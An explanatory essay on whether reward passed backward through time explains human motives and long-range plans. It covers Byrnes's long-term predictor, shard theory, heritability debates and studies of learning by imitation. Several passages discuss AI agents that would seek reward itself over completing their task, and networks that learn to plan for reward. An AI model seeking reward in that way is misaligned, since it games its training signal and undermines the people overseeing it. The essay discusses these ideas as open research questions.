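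Some of the improvement may come from differences between people, because the researchers fitted one model to everyone. The task also had no sequence to learn, since a choice never affected which options came next and its reward arrived immediately. It therefore tests how people estimate the value of a single action, not how they pass that value back to earlier actions. But a model of longer behaviour that stores only one number for each action would have the same shortcoming at every step.

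## Can reward passed backward explain human motives and long-range plans?

In the four-option task that Eckstein and colleagues analysed, people saw the result of each choice at once, but someone may book a holiday a month before enjoying it. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has pointed out that such a delay looks like a serious problem for the simplest kind of TD learning. Suppose the brain updates its values every 0.3 seconds, and each holiday moves value back by only one of these steps. A month contains 8.6 million steps, which Byrnes rounds to ten million. A person would need to go on about that many holidays before the pleasure of one could influence the decision to book.

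### A thought that lasts until the reward

Byrnes still believes the brain uses a form of TD learning. He argues that some thoughts last much longer than 0.3 seconds. Someone on the bus to a restaurant is already thinking "I'm getting lunch", and the same thought is active ten minutes later, when they take the first bite of their sandwich. If the brain attaches value to the thought instead of to each moment of the journey, the reward from eating can update that value directly, without being passed back through the ten minutes in between.

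Ten minutes is 2,000 steps. If each step had a separate value, as in the four-state example, the first step's value wouldn't rise until the 2,000th lunch. If all the steps instead share one value, the value of the thought, it doesn't change during the journey, so the TD error is zero, ignoring discounting. When lunch brings a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of the thought from 0 to 0.5. The next time the thought occurs, its value is 0.5 immediately, even if lunch is ten minutes away.

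A holiday is harder to explain because nobody thinks about one continuously for a month. But the value of the thought stays in memory, so the thought only has to be active when the reward arrives and again when the person next considers booking. Interruptions cause a different problem. Byrnes imagines doing maths homework and considering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation when an alarm reminds him of an appointment. Ordinary TD learning would adjust the value of the square-root idea towards the value of the appointment, although the two are unrelated. He therefore proposes that the brain sometimes briefly switches this learning off.

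A shared value also can't show which actions mattered. Catching the bus and humming on the way both happen before lunch, while the thought is active. The person needs another way to know that the bus is necessary.

Experiments support part of this. Animals generally learn faster when a signal lasts until the food arrives than when it ends earlier. However, those signals are lights and sounds that an experimenter controls, while Byrnes's claim is about thoughts. For that, he relies more on introspection and on how well the idea fits other evidence.

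### The long-term predictor

Byrnes has also proposed a brain circuit, the *long-term predictor*, that would learn in this way. His example is the release of digestive enzymes. One part of the circuit, the short-term predictor, learns to output the signal that it will receive 0.3 seconds later. Innate circuitry in the brainstem and hypothalamus controls a switch with two settings.

Most of the time, the switch lets the predictor's output determine how much enzyme the body makes. That output also returns to the predictor as the signal it should have predicted. Occasionally, the innate circuitry overrides the predictor. The circuitry increases production if the person is eating and has too little enzyme, and stops production if the body has been making enzyme for a long time and no food has come.

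Each override gives the predictor a correct answer, which it learns to produce slightly earlier. Between overrides, it learns to match its own next output, which is called bootstrapping, so new information changes the guess that came just before. The output comes to predict the next override, however far away it is, or the average one if overrides vary.

Byrnes thinks the brain has many of these circuits side by side, predicting things like pain, goosebumps and stress hormones. One predicts *valence*, his term for a signal of how good or bad things are overall. Suppose he is downstairs, feels cold and thinks of putting on a cosy sweater that is upstairs. When he puts it on, innate circuitry detects the warmth and sets the valence to a positive value. But getting upstairs takes 30 seconds, and nothing good happens in that time. Meanwhile, the switch passes on the predictor's guess, which is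 positive because of past experience with sweaters, and this keeps him climbing.

Valence therefore acts like a reward when the sweater is on and like a value function on the stairs, but reward and value are separate quantities in a textbook actor-critic.

Byrnes also applies the circuit to a story the psychiatrist David Burns tells about his fear of heights at school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then suddenly calm, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. On Byrnes's account, the fear predictor kept producing the same output because nothing around it changed. Eventually an innate circuit overrode it, and the resulting error retrained the predictor. The story fits the model well, but one man's memory of his recovery isn't enough evidence to prefer the model to other explanations of why facing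 a fear reduces it.

### Where the thoughts come from

Reward gives the thought of lunch its value, but in Byrnes's model the brain learns concepts such as lunch mainly by predicting its next sensory inputs, much as DreamerV3 learned a world model of Minecraft. Without such concepts, value would again have to move back 0.3 seconds at a time.

A person planning their first holiday relies even more on the world model, because the idea of a holiday has never led to a reward. The model might represent a holiday as a combination of things that have led to reward, such as swimming, rest and time with friends. Those parts would get their value from past reward, and the person would use the world model to plan the holiday.

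A further problem is how innate circuits can respond to concepts evolution could not have anticipated. An Asterisk article sympathetic to Byrnes gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of an admired scientist. Nobody is born with brain cells that represent scientists, so it is unclear what makes the innate circuitry produce shame. Byrnes proposes that each long-term predictor begins with connections from many cells that represent learned concepts. It keeps the connections that help it predict an innate reaction and weakens the rest. After some experience, a learned idea can trigger the reaction by itself.

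The article supports this with findings in other species. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond when a note is closer to or further from an adult tutor's song than expected. A bird has to learn the tutor's song, so its reward signal depends on something in its own memory. When it sings to a potential mate, the signal for errors weakens. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which act on different parts of a learning centre, so a brain can have many teaching signals at once. These findings make the design more believable, but they don't test whether a lasting thought connects a human plan to its reward, and Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

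### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner used similar ideas to explain where human values come from. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science, and Turner was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. According to their *shard theory*, a value is a shard, meaning an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form a shard that favours friendship.

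Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who enjoys juice. At first, the taste strengthens whatever made the baby grab a juice pouch it could see. The baby then learns to turn or move around until it can see a pouch, because it usually then grabs one. Later, it learns to think about where a pouch might be when none is in sight. By this stage, the baby's "juice shard", the set of decision-making habits that juice has reinforced, makes it more likely to choose any plan that its world model predicts will end in juice. Planning starts as another habit that leads to juice and spreads to other goals as it proves useful.

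The steps resemble those in the chaining model, except that reward strengthens thoughts as well as actions. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), suggests a crude rule the brain might use to assign credit. When a reward arrives, it would strengthen everything that was active in the past 30 seconds but not just before that. This credits random twitches along with useful thoughts, but the twitches don't reliably lead to reward, so they don't keep gaining strength. A month contains 86,400 periods of 30 seconds, so without lasting concepts this rule couldn't connect a holiday to a booking made a month earlier either.

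Udell writes that reward alone is too sparse to train a random network to do much in a complicated world, so the brain must also learn by prediction. He also points out that shard theory doesn't explain well why people get better at assigning credit as they grow older. An adult may realise years later, without any new punishment, that a remark in a meeting was a mistake. In shard theory, innate circuits assign credit, and they can't process that kind of reasoning. Udell suggests that people may influence what they learn by choosing what to think about, but admits this explanation is incomplete.

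A later comparison of the theory with psychology and neuroscience, also titled *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. But it raises a related objection, that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which could make what people learn to value less dependent on the situation.

Reasoning can also change what a person wants without any new reward. In an example from de Font Reaulx (2026), someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. De Font Reaulx treats reward as evidence about what is valuable, which a person can combine with other evidence. Byrnes's model can also explain the example if the thought of calories already has a negative value. In both accounts, the person needs to know what calories are, and they didn't learn that from reward.

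### Does reward become the goal?

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people need not ultimately want reward itself, even if reward builds their motives. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can't have both. For example, it would choose to get the reward for eating pizza without eating any, rather than eat pizza and get no reward.

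Turner argues that training doesn't automatically produce an agent that seeks reward. In the policy gradient update, the return sets how much each action's probability changes, but the agent doesn't need to know the return or think about it. When a baby finds juice, the reward strengthens the thoughts the baby was having, which were about juice, so the child comes to want juice.

People's existing values could explain why many avoid heroin even though they know how rewarding it is. Udell describes these values as working together to prevent an experience that would create a new, stronger value. Byrnes gives a similar explanation, in which people foresee that a drug would change what they want. They can therefore keep their values partly by never trying some things. The proof for Q-learning requires an agent to try everything, which would include every addictive drug.

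Byrnes would weaken Turner's conclusion from "won't" to "won't necessarily". If reward and completing the task always coincide early in training, the agent may come to want either one, or both, and it is hard to predict which. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which improve the policy directly without learning to predict the environment. People seem to use such predictions, at least for important decisions, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to them. *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the argument can still fail within this limit, because model-free training can produce a network that learns to plan internally, and it may plan to get reward.

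### A cue that outlasts its reward

Turner's argument and shard theory both hold only if learning can create new ends, things that someone wants for their own sake. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews the evidence that it can, and separates this from the evidence that people and animals learn new means to ends they already have. For example, a rat that presses a lever to see a light may want the light for itself, or it may expect food to follow.

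In 2005, Parkinson and colleagues tested whether rats want a cue for itself or only as a step towards a reward. The rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so they no longer wanted it. Later, the rats could press a lever that produced only the cue, and they still did. They would have had no reason to press it if they had wanted the cue only as a step towards sugar water.

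An earlier experiment by Rescorla added a second cue. Rats learned that a light came before food and then, with no food, that a tone came before the light. After the researchers made the food unattractive, the rats stopped reacting to the light but still reacted to the tone, so their response to the tone depended less on the food's value. The experiment measured only the rats' reactions, though, and Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether a rat would work to hear such a tone after the food lost its value.

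Rigoli suggests that evolution favoured this kind of learning because it simplifies decisions. Someone who values money for its own sake doesn't have to work out what it will buy each time they choose whether to earn some. The drawback is that a learned want can persist after its original purpose has gone, as it did in Parkinson's rats. In the doughnut example, by contrast, a new fact changes the want immediately. Human motives probably include both kinds of want.

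These experiments are the best support for the claim that passing reward backward can produce new motives, but they involve rats and chains of one or two cues. Extending the idea to abstract values requires another step, and Rigoli describes his proposal for it as speculation. He imagines a person who has learned through social approval to enjoy religious services, wear traditional clothes and obey their parents. The brain might then infer a more general goal, respecting tradition, and pursue it in new situations.

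### Fear of death and love of children

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Turner's essay that two common motives, the fear of death and the desire for one's children to succeed, fit poorly with the theory that all desires come from learning on innate reward. He thought it more plausible that reward learning is one of several processes in the brain.

Fear of death is a difficult case for any account based on experience, because nobody can die and then learn from it. Byrnes doubts that people are born with this fear. Young children don't know about death, and when they learn about it, the idea is unlikely to involve exactly the same brain cells in every child, so genes can't connect those cells to fear in advance. An adult might still avoid death by reasoning that it would prevent everything else they want. This explains careful driving better than it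 explains dread in someone who can do nothing about the danger.

A defender of reward learning could explain why parents want their children to succeed by starting with innate rewards for a baby's smile or for comforting the baby. These would give value to the parent's idea of that particular child, and then to anything the parent expects to be good for the child. People also want their adopted children to succeed, which supports this explanation. But it depends on innate rewards that are already quite specific to caring for children, and on a world model that can predict outcomes decades ahead. Both sides argue from plausibility, and whether either motive comes from reward learning remains an open question.

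### What heritability shows

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a more detailed criticism in October 2022. Shard theory assumes that most brain circuits start out mostly random and that genes supply fairly crude reward circuitry. Miller called this a relatively "blank slate" view and argued that it conflicts with research on *heritability*, the share of variation among people in a population that is due to genetic differences.

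Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined studies of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically had little effect. Political values have a heritability of about 0.4. In the simplest model, where a shared upbringing has no effect, this means that political values correlate at 0.4 between identical twins and 0.2 between non-identical twins. He lists similar findings for moral and religious values, food preferences and parenting.

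Pope and Turner replied that they had never meant to deny this, and roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait. Their theory concerns how genes can influence values, given that genes can't directly specify concepts a person hasn't learned yet. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although evolution is unlikely to have built circuits for algebra. Genes could affect it indirectly, for example by changing how some brain regions learn.

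Byrnes suggested that genes could influence people's values through their reward circuitry, since people who inherit slightly different circuitry will learn to like different things. He likes thousands of things, including a brand of chocolate, a river near his home and one of his neighbours, and there can't be a separate gene for each. But genes for taste or a sense of beauty could influence many of them.

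Miller also argued that shard theory predicts that heritability falls as people gain experience, whereas it often rises. For intelligence, he cited a rise from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood. This didn't surprise Byrnes, who argued that adults have had more chances than children to meet ideas and ways of life that suit their innate rewards. A child with an inherited leaning towards authoritarian politics, for example, may never have heard an argument for it. Byrnes added that the rewards themselves change with age, as they do at puberty.

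These replies show that heritable values are compatible with learning from reward. They don't show that the values arose that way, because genes that built a value more directly would also make it heritable. Heritability also concerns only differences between people. If everyone loved their children equally, there would be no differences to explain, so the heritability of that love would be undefined even if the love were entirely innate.

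Turner had argued that genes can't search a developed brain for the concept of death in order to attach fear to it. Miller's other argument, which doesn't depend on heritability, was that genes don't search a developed body for the design of the spine either, yet people have spines, because selection keeps whichever genes happen to build something useful. Pope and Turner accept that evolution can produce complicated things, but they think it has to work around learned concepts having no predictable place in the brain.

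### Learning plans from other people

A critic of shard theory argued in 2023 that what looks like long-range planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people copy from one another, and that it doesn't grow out of rewarded habits. Byrnes had used the example of ordering a cake well before eating it. The critic had often enjoyed cake but had never thought of ordering one a week ahead, and suspected that people who do so learned it from others. Similarly, many teenagers start looking at universities because others their age do, without working backward from a goal in life.

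Copying other people would explain much of how someone learns to book a holiday in advance. Over many generations, people copied behaviours that made others successful, so culture preserved plans whose benefits arrive late. Someone who adopts such a plan can get approval straight away. Reward would still reinforce the copying, but it wouldn't have to be passed back from the holiday to the booking. MONA works in a similar way, since an overseer's approval can teach an agent to take a step even though the agent is never rewarded for that step's later payoff.

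The argument rests almost entirely on introspection, and its author admits to knowing little about the relevant research. It also doesn't easily explain new plans, because somebody has to make a plan before anyone can copy it. In the experiment, the scrub-jays stored food for the next morning without another bird's plan to copy, so at least some preparation for the future doesn't require culture. But the jays prepared only one night ahead, and people may need much more help from others to plan a decade ahead.

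Experiments show that people copy behaviour without any reward for it. In 1961, Albert Bandura and colleagues had children watch an adult attack a doll. Nobody rewarded or punished the adult, but the children were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had not watched. Rigoli proposes that people sometimes copy the goal as well as the action. A child might infer that the adult wanted to damage the doll, and begin to want that too. He calls this *imitative incentive learning*. Unlike conditioned reinforcement, it does not require anything to be paired with an existing reward.

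It is hard to show that someone has copied an end. In a 2004 study by Aarts and colleagues, reading about a person trying to earn money made participants try harder to get money, but only if they already cared about it. Rigoli points out that this looks like activating an old goal rather than acquiring a new one. In a 1976 study by Arenson, children who watched others receive a reward after a visual cue later worked to see the cue themselves. They may have wanted the cue for its own sake or expected a reward to follow, and Arenson did not run the test that Parkinson's group used on rats to distinguish these two explanations.

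### What the dispute is about

Some of the disagreement is about words. Christiano doubted that people are "purely" reinforcement learners. Byrnes replied that engineers call an artificial agent a reinforcement learning agent even if its program also contains a world model trained by prediction and many other parts. He agrees that genes specify some circuits in detail, such as the one that regulates heart rate. Pope and Turner also combine innate rewards with learning by prediction. None of them believes that reward passed backward builds a human mind by itself.

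They disagree about how specific the innate part is. Pope and Turner expect simple rewards and general learning to explain most of human motivation. Byrnes thinks the innate reward circuitry is intricate, though far simpler than the desires it helps to produce. Miller expects many adaptations for particular problems, such as recognising relatives or responding to a rival. One test would be to look for motives that appear reliably in people who haven't had the experiences thought to teach those motives.

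Settling the disagreement about planning requires different evidence. If Byrnes is right, brain activity that represents the planned outcome should be present both when a person makes the plan and when the reward arrives, and people should learn more from a single success when the activity is present at both times. If people mostly copy their plans from others, those who have never seen anyone prepare for a certain kind of delayed reward should rarely prepare for it themselves, even after enjoying it several times.
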